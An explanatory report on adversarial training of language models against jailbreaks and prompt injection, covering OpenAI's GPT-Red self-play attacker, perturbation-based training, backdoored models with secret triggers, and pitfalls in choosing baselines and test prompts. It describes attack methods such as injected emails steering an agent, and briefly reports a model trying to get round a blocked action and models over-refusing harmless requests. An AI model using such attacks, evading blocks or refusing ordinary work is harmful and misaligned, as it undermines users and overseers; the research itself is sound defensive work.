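Labellers supplied the adversarial data by trying to get around GPT-4's rules, and OpenAI collected their rankings of the model's responses. Suppose a labeller disguises a forbidden request as fiction, and one response complies while another refuses. If the labeller ranks the refusal higher, the reward model learns to score refusal above compliance despite the disguise.

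OpenAI reported that training on the labellers' prompts made the model more robust but "does not fully solve the problem of 'jailbreaks'". For example, GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests written in Morse code that it refused in English. The labellers had attacked particular versions of the model, and developers could not tell from training on those prompts which attacks would work on the next version. They have to search again for each new version, which is slow when people do the searching.

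By late 2025, OpenAI had automated much of this cycle for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which reads web pages and acts on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. The attacker could test a draft in a simulator, which returned a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, which gave OpenAI's attacker an advantage.

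In one demonstration, an injection in an email caused the agent to send the user's resignation letter instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent on attacks that still worked and released the improved version to all Atlas users. The company can also add techniques from real attacks to the cycle. Even so, it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

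### How GPT-Red learns to attack

With GPT-Red, OpenAI went further and trained the defenders at the same time as the attacker, a method known as self-play. Wallace and colleagues start with two kinds of capable reasoning model, an attacker and its defenders, and repeat these steps:

1. The training program selects a task, such as answering a question with the help of web search, and one of the defender models.
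2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool the defender uses, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak a password.
3. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
4. Automated checks look for attacks that break the rules of the exercise. An invalid attack earns no reward.
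5. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. Computer code or a language model grades the result. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker may change only what an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result or a few unimportant files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the item it will alter. After each trial run in step 3, it may also see everything the defender did and the probabilities the defender assigned to its words.

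Wallace and colleagues showed why the trial runs are useful in an experiment with an attacker that had no such training. With a fixed number of queries to the defender, the attacker succeeded more often when it used them to revise its attack than when it made independent attempts, especially when it had many queries.

The checks in step 4 stop the attacker from earning rewards by altering things a real attacker could not reach. In the jailbreak exercises, they also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation or a similar change. The defender is rewarded for completing its task because it could otherwise learn to abandon any task that involved text from outside.

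OpenAI adapted most of the exercises from tasks it already used to train models in browsing, email, coding and other work. This lets OpenAI produce attacks for new kinds of task as its models learn them, without designing every exercise from scratch.

### Why the attacker needs several defenders

In early trials with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks, as Gopher had done. Using a group of defenders with different strengths makes a narrow range less rewarding, because an attack that defeats one defender may fail against another. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tested the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to target weaknesses specific to each defender.

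The researchers also tested whether training the attacker was worthwhile. They trained a small GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker. The first was a fixed model that followed a prompt, the second could also make trial runs, and the third kept learning through self-play. The model that faced the third attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant to direct injections in tests kept out of training.

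Because these runs differed mainly in the attacker, they are better evidence for self-play than any comparison between released models. The exercises were direct injections, many with rules that a program could check, so the result may not extend to jailbreaks, which are harder to grade.

Training the attacker against a fixed defender also worked less well. The resulting attackers were good at breaking that defender, but they did worse against others and were more likely to repeat themselves.

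For the full version of GPT-Red, OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. The defenders included OpenAI's most robust earlier models. OpenAI reports in its announcement that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues caution in their paper that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try.

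OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks and included them in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, which had not taken part in the self-play. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders can't use GPT-Red's skills.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists familiar and held-out attacks

GPT-5.6's failure rate on attacks ranges from almost 0% to nearly 50%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the tests and baselines.

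| Result for GPT-5.6 | Attacks in the test | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times fewer failures | OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections | Its best production model of four months earlier, which it did not name |
| 0.05% failures | GPT-Red's direct injections | None stated |
| 95.9% resisted | Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | GPT-5.1, which resisted 5.2% |
| Between 50% and 89% resisted | Held-out indirect injections | None stated with these figures |
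| Less than 4% attack success | GPT-Red's new attacks in the copy of the 2025 competition | Earlier models from GPT-5.3 onwards |
| 100% resisted | Human-written attacks from the same competition | None stated |

The sixfold improvement is probably measured against a model that had already trained on some attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. OpenAI did not name this baseline, but it had used those versions to train its production models, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. OpenAI also did not specify whether the 0.05% failure rate comes from the same test as the sixfold improvement. If it does, the earlier model failed on only about 0.3% of the attacks.

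GPT-5.1 is a much weaker baseline. It had learned to give the developer's rules priority over the user's, but it had not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. It failed on 94.8% of attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, compared with 4.1% for GPT-5.6, a 23-fold difference. The improvement is also large because the test contains only one type of attack, and GPT-5.1 had almost no resistance to it.

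The 0.05% figure mainly shows that GPT-5.6 had learned to resist GPT-Red. The test tasks were new, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker. The figure is also an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, not the share of goals it eventually achieved.

The held-out tests are more informative about unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues constructed them in three ways:

- **Stronger attacks.** They measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded over repeated trials against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
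- **New collections of tasks.** They kept one collection out of training in each broad area, such as web search.
- **A new area.** They kept out all agentic coding, in which the model works with files and other software tools to complete a programming task.

Between 11% and almost 50% of the attacks in these held-out tests succeeded against GPT-5.6, compared with 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The attacks' unfamiliarity explains only part of this gap. The held-out tests also used indirect injections, and one of them contained only attacks that had already proved effective. Wallace and colleagues also say that ambiguous tasks and grading errors sometimes prevent any model from scoring 100%.

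In the copy of the 2025 competition, GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, but fewer than 4% succeeded. The test left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so real attackers should succeed less often. None of the human-written attacks succeeded, but this is weaker evidence because people wrote them for earlier models and could not adapt them. The grader recorded one of these attacks as a success, but a person checked it and found that the grader was wrong.

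Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved". They say that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or develop over several messages, and on content-policy jailbreaks. All the results in the table concern prompt injection, so they provide little evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists jailbreaks.

### Independent tests of self-play

Two studies from outside OpenAI tested self-play on jailbreaks, using much smaller models. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model played both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrote harmful requests to look innocent and innocent requests to look harmful. As the defender, it earned rewards for refusing the harmful requests and answering the innocent ones. A separate classifier judged the responses.

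Liu and colleagues also proved that self-play would produce a safe defender under ideal conditions. In their simplified game, the defender tries to maximise a score and the attacker tries to minimise it. Unsafe responses score below zero, and a plain refusal scores zero. The game is at equilibrium when neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt still led to an unsafe response, the attacker could use it, and the defender could then do better by refusing, so at least one of them would have a reason to change. At equilibrium, the defender must therefore respond safely to every prompt.

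This resembles the guarantee that Mądry and colleagues sought for image classifiers, and it has similar practical limits. Training may never reach equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching it exactly is difficult in practice. Also, "safe" means only that the scoring model rates the response as safe.

Their experiments did show a benefit from self-play over training on a fixed collection of attacks. On the adversarial prompts in the WildJailbreak test, attacks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. On DAN, another set of jailbreaks, the two methods had almost equal attack success rates, at 10.4% and 10.6%. Self-play may have had a larger advantage on WildJailbreak because the plain requests that the attacker rewrote during training also came from WildJailbreak.

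Self-play also produced more varied attacks. When the researchers trained only the attacker, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas with self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Self-play took 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks, but the difference disappeared when both methods included additional training on ordinary conversations.

Liu and colleagues report safety improvements of "up to 95%". That figure comes from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, whose rate of harmful responses to plain requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On adversarial prompts from the same test, the rate fell from 23.7% to 9.4%, a reduction of 60%. Attackers who could adapt over several messages succeeded more often. Their success rate against three Qwen models was 76–88% before self-play and 62–80% after it.

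Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used separate models for the attacker and defender and updated them in turn. They trained the attacker alone first because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, so the defender would otherwise have won too easily. A stronger attacker seemed to produce a more robust defender. On WildJailbreak, attacks on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 85.9% of the time before training, 31.7% after training with an attacker of the same size, and 21.2% after training with one twice as large. However, the defender trained with the larger attacker was also more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resembled attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

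The improvement was smaller on DAN, where the success rate fell from 39.3% to 25.7% with the smaller attacker and 24.0% with the larger one. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be because their attacker had converged on a narrow range of approaches, so the defender was trained on few other kinds of jailbreak. AdvGame, a similar method that uses a different training algorithm, reduced the rate to 10.3%.

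They tried two techniques that make the attacker's choice of words less predictable, but neither restored a real variety of tactics. They suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies, as Beutel and colleagues did, or training it against a more varied group of defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

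## Training against perturbations inside the model

Finding attacks in ordinary text takes a lot of computation, and a developer has to keep finding new ones as the model improves. Some researchers instead attack the model by altering the numbers it computes from a prompt, then train it to respond safely despite the alteration. This takes much less computation and makes small open models more resistant to several kinds of written jailbreak, but it can leave them vulnerable to simple rewordings.

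### The worst-case objective

The goal is the one that Mądry and colleagues set for image classifiers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write it as a single objective:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- x is an input and y is the response the developer wants. E is the average over all such pairs in the training set.
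- δ is a change to the input, and T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x.
- f_θ(x + δ) is the model's output for the changed input.
- L is the loss, a number that rises as the output departs from y.

The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each input. The outer part looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss when every input is changed this way.

Someone attacking a language model usually wants a particular harmful response, not just any wrong one. In this setting, x is a harmful request, y is a refusal and ŷ is the harmful response. The inner search looks for the δ that makes ŷ most probable, and training then reduces this loss:

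−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ)

Here p(y | x + δ) is the probability that the model gives response y to the changed request. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more probable, and the second falls as the harmful response becomes less probable.

### Why text is slow to search

For text, T(x) might contain every string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that an attacker could add to a request, which is about 10^90 strings for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A widely used search method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, but it still has to run the model on many candidates to see which ones help. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model) and 5 backward passes (calculations of the gradient) for each attack in R2D2, an early method for training language models on such attacks.

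A language model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes more lists of numbers, called activations. All these numbers can change by any amount, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly, as with the pixels of an image. Xhonneux and colleagues needed only 10 forward and 10 backward passes per attack.

The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, so no user could type them. The simulated attacker is freer than a real one in some respects, because it can move the embeddings in any direction. But it must stay close to the original request, while a real attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

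### The training loop

Training on embeddings repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful response.
2. Calculate how a small change to each token's embedding would affect the probability of the harmful response, and move the embeddings a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. If the total change to an embedding exceeds a fixed limit, ε, shrink it back to the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
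4. Keep the perturbation fixed and calculate the loss for the safe and harmful responses.
5. Add a second loss, the utility loss, which measures how improbable the model finds good answers to ordinary, unaltered prompts.
6. Update the parameters to reduce the total loss, and start again with a new batch.

Without step 5, the model could reduce its loss by refusing every request. Some developers instead penalise the model when its predictions on ordinary prompts differ from those it made before adversarial training.

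Latent adversarial training uses the same loop but perturbs the activations of later layers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical set-up that perturbs the embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24. The inner search takes 16 steps, and training then updates the model's parameters four times against the resulting perturbation.

### Perturbing embeddings

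Xhonneux and colleagues applied their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), to five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They tested the models on 40 HarmBench requests with GCG and two attacks that produce readable text. In one of these, PAIR, a second language model revises the request based on the target's answers.

PAIR succeeded on 10% of the requests against Zephyr-7B trained with CAT, compared with 40% against a similar model trained with R2D2. The two models had different starting points, so the training methods may not explain the whole gap. After CAT, PAIR still often succeeded against two of the other models, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B.

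A variant called CAPO has no utility term in its loss. Instead, it discourages large changes by comparing the probabilities of the two responses with those from the original model. Phi-3-mini resisted every attack in the main test after training with CAPO. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma in the same way but without perturbations, and it became no more robust, which is good evidence that the perturbations caused the improvement.

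The estimated savings depend on the measure. Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 needed 299 times as much computation as their approach, which matches the total number of passes they list for CAPO. *MixAT* (2025) later estimated that training Zephyr-7B cost $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT, or about ten times as much with R2D2.

### Perturbing later layers

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) moved the attack to deeper layers of the network in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They suspected that ordinary fine-tuning suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Deeper layers represent more abstract features of a text than individual words, so they hoped that perturbing these layers would reach the source of the harmful behaviour.

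They perturbed four layers at once, with a separate limit for each, and combined this with embedding perturbations. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's answer.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training without perturbations | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
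| Refusal training with perturbations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, but adding perturbations made it less vulnerable than the original model. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers estimate that, in some cases, most of the responses their grader marked as successful attacks were false alarms, so the true success rates may be lower. They also jailbroke the trained model by hand, for example by presenting a harmful request as a history question.

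On the older Llama-2-7B, the method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. It used about 36 times fewer GPU hours, which also depend on how efficiently each method uses the hardware.

Latent training can also address failures when nobody knows which prompts cause them. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five models that other researchers had trained to respond harmfully whenever a secret trigger appeared. For one model, responses to triggered prompts had an average reward-model score of −10.1 before training. Without using the trigger, ordinary preference training raised the score to −4.3, and preference training with latent perturbations raised it to 2.5.

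The method is difficult to tune. Sheshadri and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the training data, the choice of layers and the size of the perturbation. *MixAT* used the public code but could not reproduce the robustness of the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. At least one of seven attacks succeeded on 40% of requests against the released model and 67.5% against the retrained one. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers a lighter version that avoids updating all the model's parameters, and advises against intervening in very late layers.

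### Adding written attacks

Written and embedding attacks appear to expose different weaknesses. *MixAT* combines them by rewriting a harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbing the embeddings of the rewritten version. By default, half the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals, and the embeddings are perturbed in both.

The table shows how often attacks on Zephyr-7B succeeded on 40 HarmBench requests. Under "Any attack", a request counts as broken if at least one of seven attacks, which include simply asking, succeeded.

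| Training | Persuasive rewrites | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | – |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | $192 |
| Embeddings only (CAT) | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | $20 |
| Rewrites only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | $9 |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | $80 |

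Training only on rewrites nearly eliminated failures on rewrites but left the model vulnerable to GCG. Training only on embeddings protected much better against GCG but less well against rewrites. Combining the two reduced the share of requests that at least one attack could break to 15%, and used less compute than CAT because training took fewer steps.

Each request counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. The paper's text gives MixAT's overall rate as 12.5%, one request fewer than in its table. But the gap between MixAT and the methods it combines is much larger than one request, and similar gaps appeared on Llama-3-8B and two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

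The attacks also have to be updated as the model changes during training. When the researchers generated them all in advance against the original model, the overall rate doubled to 25% on Zephyr-7B and rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B.

The improvement came with a considerable loss of usefulness. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the Llama model's compliance fell from 98% to 40%.

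### Rewordings that a fixed set of prompts misses

A model may resist an elaborate attack and still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to the fixed set of prompts used in training. The inner search finds bad perturbations near each prompt, but other natural wordings of the same request may be too far away for it to reach, and a more thorough search around the same prompts would not solve this problem.

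To address this, the researchers generated many more prompts. Most language models write from left to right, so they produce a response from a prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so the researchers gave it a harmful response and had it write a prompt that could have produced it. For each type of harmful request, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were training. They then applied CAT to the resulting 1,600 prompts.

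The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection. "Random edits" means changes such as scrambled words and odd capitalisation, and "generated prompts" come from a diffusion model.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Generated prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
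| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts and CAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, the new method reduced the share of requests that any attack could break to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT.

The same kind of MixAT model had an overall rate of 15% in the MixAT paper's own test but 77% here, almost entirely because of the generated prompts. These prompts expose a serious weakness, and Hu and colleagues found that such prompts also worked on models other than the one attacked.

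The size of the new method's advantage is less certain, because the training and the hardest test both used prompts from a diffusion model. The method did no better than MixAT overall on the other attacks in the table. None of the five attacks used translation or past-tense rewording, the examples that motivated the work, so the test doesn't directly show whether the method defends against them.

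Further experiments support the explanation. After training on one generated prompt for each type of request, attacks using generated prompts succeeded 54% of the time, and after training on 16, they succeeded 22% of the time. The prompts' effectiveness also mattered, since training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 left a success rate of 61%, higher than after training on a single effective prompt.

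Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from using generated prompts in place of real ones. If the absolute value of the loss never exceeds M, the average loss on generated prompts differs from the average on real ones by at most 2Mε. Here ε is the distance between the two distributions of prompts, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The limit is only informative if ε is small, which is hard to check because nobody has the full distribution of prompts that lead to harmful responses.

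### Why embedding perturbations help against text

It isn't obvious why training on altered embeddings should protect a model against text attacks, since the perturbations are small and rarely correspond to words. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies this question in a much simpler model, which receives N solved examples of a linear relationship and has to predict the answer to a new one. The attacker may alter the last M examples by up to ρ each, which resembles adding an adversarial string to the end of a prompt.

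They train this model against embedding perturbations of size up to ε and prove that its error under attack is at most of this order, plus a constant:

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × S ÷ (s⁴ + ε⁴)

The singular values of the embedding matrix measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. S is the sum of their fourth powers, and s is the smallest of them. Because ε is in the denominator, training against larger perturbations lowers the limit on the error, even though the attacker alters the inputs, not the embeddings.

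The formula for the trained model suggests why. For a given embedding matrix, a larger ε makes the prediction respond less to all the examples, including any that the attacker has altered, but also less to genuine information. If ε were extremely large, the model would resist attacks but be of no use, because it would always predict something close to zero.

Fu and Wang's proof assumes a simplified model with a single attention layer and no nonlinear steps, normally distributed data, and training that minimises a simpler loss that is never lower than the real one. It also assumes particular starting parameters and embeddings no larger than the inputs. The result is an upper limit on the error, so lowering it does not guarantee a lower error. The proof makes the transfer from embeddings to text plausible, but doesn't establish that the same mechanism operates in a real language model.

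Fu and Wang used the theory to modify CAT, adding a penalty that makes the singular values more equal. The results on six real models were mixed. On Vicuna-7B, a grader preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model 77% of the time before training, 37% after CAT and 65% after the modified version, which was slightly less robust than CAT. On Llama-3.1-8B, the modified version preserved less usefulness than CAT, at 30% against 46%. Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial loss a smaller weight in the modified version, which could explain some of the benefit. Changing the strength of the new penalty made little difference.

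### Choosing between perturbations and written prompts

The main reason to train on perturbations is that it takes little compute. A small team can run the whole process on one or two GPUs and generate new attacks at every step, without training a separate attacker as in self-play. Developers can also target a hidden failure without knowing which prompt triggers it. They need access to the model's parameters. They must also repeat the process for each model, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* about fine-tuning defences generally. However, the defence adds little computation when people use the model.

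Written prompts have the advantage that people can read them, check that they are realistic and reuse them on another model. Training on them has also worked well against prompt injection. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on strong written injections, with a new loss. An attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% against the previous best defence, which used weaker injections in training. The researchers have released the injections, so other developers can avoid much of the search.

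For jailbreaks, the MixAT results support training against both perturbations inside the model and written prompts. If the budget allows only a few additions to CAT, a varied set of written prompts should come first. The evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the best combination may be different for a much larger model.

A model can overfit to the perturbations, learning to resist them without learning to recognise harmful requests in general. One sign of this is a large gap in success rates between attack types. In the test by Hu and colleagues, random edits never succeeded against the CAT version of Llama-3-8B, but generated prompts succeeded 88% of the time. A developer should therefore test with both the perturbations and written attacks of a kind not used in training. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) takes this approach, using embedding attacks to approximate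 the worst case and written attacks to represent realistic threats.

Another sign is that the model reacts to the style of a request instead of its content. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused to tell a story when commanded directly but agreed when asked politely, and that it responded to harmful requests in the same way. Most of the harmful requests in R2D2's training data were commands.

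Standard knowledge tests can miss this problem because they often leave out the formatting that marks a chat message, and the model may refuse only when that formatting is present. The R2D2 version of Zephyr-7B scored 56.1% on MMLU, almost the same as the original model, but answered only 30% of a set of simple, harmless requests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) report a similar warning sign in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, which tests a method that gives more weight to the most successful perturbations. One version of Llama-3-8B resisted every attack in their test but complied with only 65% of harmless requests.

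## Choosing the baseline model and the test prompts

To report an improvement, a developer must choose an earlier model to compare against and a set of prompts to run on both. These choices can affect the reported figure more than the training does. Badly chosen prompts can make one of two identical models appear 80% safer than the other.

### Settings to fix for both models

A model's failure rate depends partly on how the developer runs it. For each model, the developer should report:

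- the version and its date
- the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model
- the reasoning effort, or how much the model works through a problem before answering
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's choice of words varies between attempts
- whether external filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests or responses, were on or off
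- the policy, the grader and the exact prompts

Everything except the version should normally be the same for both models. If the aim is to compare two products as customers receive them, each model should run with its own default system prompt, reasoning effort and filters.

A model's name may not identify its version. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version, under the same name, in its coding tool Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document about the update. OpenAI tested the August version's safety at the lowest reasoning effort, which accounts for most use, and its capabilities at the highest. It had published some results for the July version across a range of effort levels, so readers can compare two models at the same level.

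Filters can hide a large change in the underlying model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biology test in which the model should refuse to help people evade screening. With OpenAI's filters off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request. With all safeguards on, every version refused every request, so a test of the complete product would have shown no improvement.

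Sampling settings matter most when a test allows repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models at many settings. At nearly all of these settings, a single response was harmful about 20% of the time. But at higher temperatures, more of the requests produced at least one harmful response out of 49. A developer who raised the temperature for only one model could make that model look less safe.

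Small changes in wording also affect results. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in eight models, asked the same question in five equivalent ways, and each model's score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points.

### Which earlier model to use

To credit an improvement to adversarial training, a developer should compare the new model with a copy trained the same way, but with a similar amount of ordinary safety training in place of the adversarial data. In the experiments with perturbations on Llama-3-8B, for example, the full training made attacks that supply the beginning of the answer 86% less successful than they were against the original model, but only 50% less successful than they were against a model given refusal training without perturbations.

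Companies usually compare a new model with an earlier release, but the two differ in more than adversarial training. They also have to decide which version of the earlier release to use.

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026, before GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it in ChatGPT. The table shows how often each version produced disallowed gore on the same difficult prompts. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did so 23.5% of the time.

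| Version of GPT-5.5 Instant | Failure rate | Change with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.6% | 41% fewer failures |
| May update | 20.3% | 16% more failures |
| June update | 17.3% | 36% more failures |

OpenAI chose the June update as the baseline because people were using it at the time, and acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol performed worse than it on gore. If OpenAI had used the original version instead, it could have announced a 41% improvement.

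For most comparisons, OpenAI retests the latest versions of earlier models. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it warns that these results may differ from those it published at launch. It also repeats its warning that scores from past cards are generally not comparable with new ones.

A baseline model's reported score can change within weeks. In early September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get round a blocked action in 5% of runs of one test. Later that month, after slightly updating its tests, it reported 7.3% for the same model. If a new model scored 5% on the updated test, it would look no better than GPT-5.6 Sol when compared with the first figure, but its rate would be almost a third lower than the second.

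### Prompts that do not test the policy

Some published sets of "harmful" requests contain many that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that other researchers had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. The original study counted 31% to 52% of these requests as successful attacks before applying any jailbreak, depending on the model. In some categories the rate was over 80%.

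One of the requests about adult content only asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that any answer to one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven of the ten were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several asked whether the model could do something forbidden, without asking it to do so. The original study had nevertheless presented its high success rate in this category as evidence that jailbreaks could defeat OpenAI's ban.

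Harmless prompts can make an improvement look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a test contains 80 harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones, and the grader counts every answer as a failure. The old model answers 40 of the harmful prompts and the new one answers 8, a reduction of 80%. If both models also answer all the harmless prompts, failures fall from 60 to 28, a reduction of only 53%. If the old model answers the harmless prompts but the new one refuses them, failures fall from 60 to 8, a reduction of 87%, because over-refusal is counted as an improvement.

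Before the test, someone who knows the policy should check whether a full answer to each prompt would break a specific rule. They should recheck old prompt sets when the policy changes.

### When different prompts reverse the result

Even a good set of prompts covers only some of the ways a model can fail. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, the same two models as in OpenAI's claim of an 82% reduction. It used the March 1, 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the March 14, 2023 version of GPT-4. The table shows how often each model produced toxic text with an ordinary system prompt.

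| Prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test, non-toxic prompts | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Standard test, toxic prompts | 32% | 31% |
| Prompts generated by GPT-3.5 | 7% | 17% |
| Prompts generated by GPT-4 | 13% | 19% |

On the first set, GPT-4 looks 75% safer than GPT-3.5, but the difference is only about 11 of roughly 1,200 prompts. On the generated prompts, GPT-4 failed more often than GPT-3.5, whichever model wrote them.

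When the researchers used a jailbreaking system prompt, both models produced toxic text almost every time. GPT-4's worst responses to the non-toxic prompts were more toxic, averaging 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues suggest GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it followed instructions more precisely, including misleading ones.

An average over all these prompts would depend mainly on how many of each kind the test contained. A developer should report results for plain requests and each type of attack separately, so that an improvement on one cannot hide a decline on another.

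### Saturated tests and their replacements

A test is saturated when recent models pass almost every prompt, so it can no longer show which is safer. One of OpenAI's tests uses known prompt injections in connectors, which link a model to services such as email. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of them, GPT-5.2 97.1% and GPT-5.4 99.8%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both resisted 100%, and OpenAI dropped the test for GPT-6 Astra.

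A perfect score on known attacks does not mean a model is secure. The security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models with 1,810 indirect injections from its public competitions. OpenAI reports that, within 15 attempts, an estimated 27.0% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

A test can saturate quickly when the model has been trained on similar attacks. OpenAI disclosed in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that its two injection tests for GPT-5.2 came from the same data as its training examples. The high scores therefore did not show whether the model could resist new attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that if the training data included the test prompts themselves, the comparison with an older model would be invalid, even though both were given the same test.

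A saturated test is still useful for checking that old attacks have not started working again. But to measure further progress, developers have to remove the easy prompts or find harder ones. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted the StrongREJECT jailbreak test and removed the examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely.

This kind of filtering does not change the relative reduction in failure rate between two models if it removes only prompts that both always pass. Suppose the old model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new one on 10, and the developer removes 900 such prompts. The failure rates rise from 2% and 1% to 20% and 10%. The reduction is still 50%, but the difference grows from 1 percentage point to 10. The filtered test also can't detect a later model's failures on the removed prompts.

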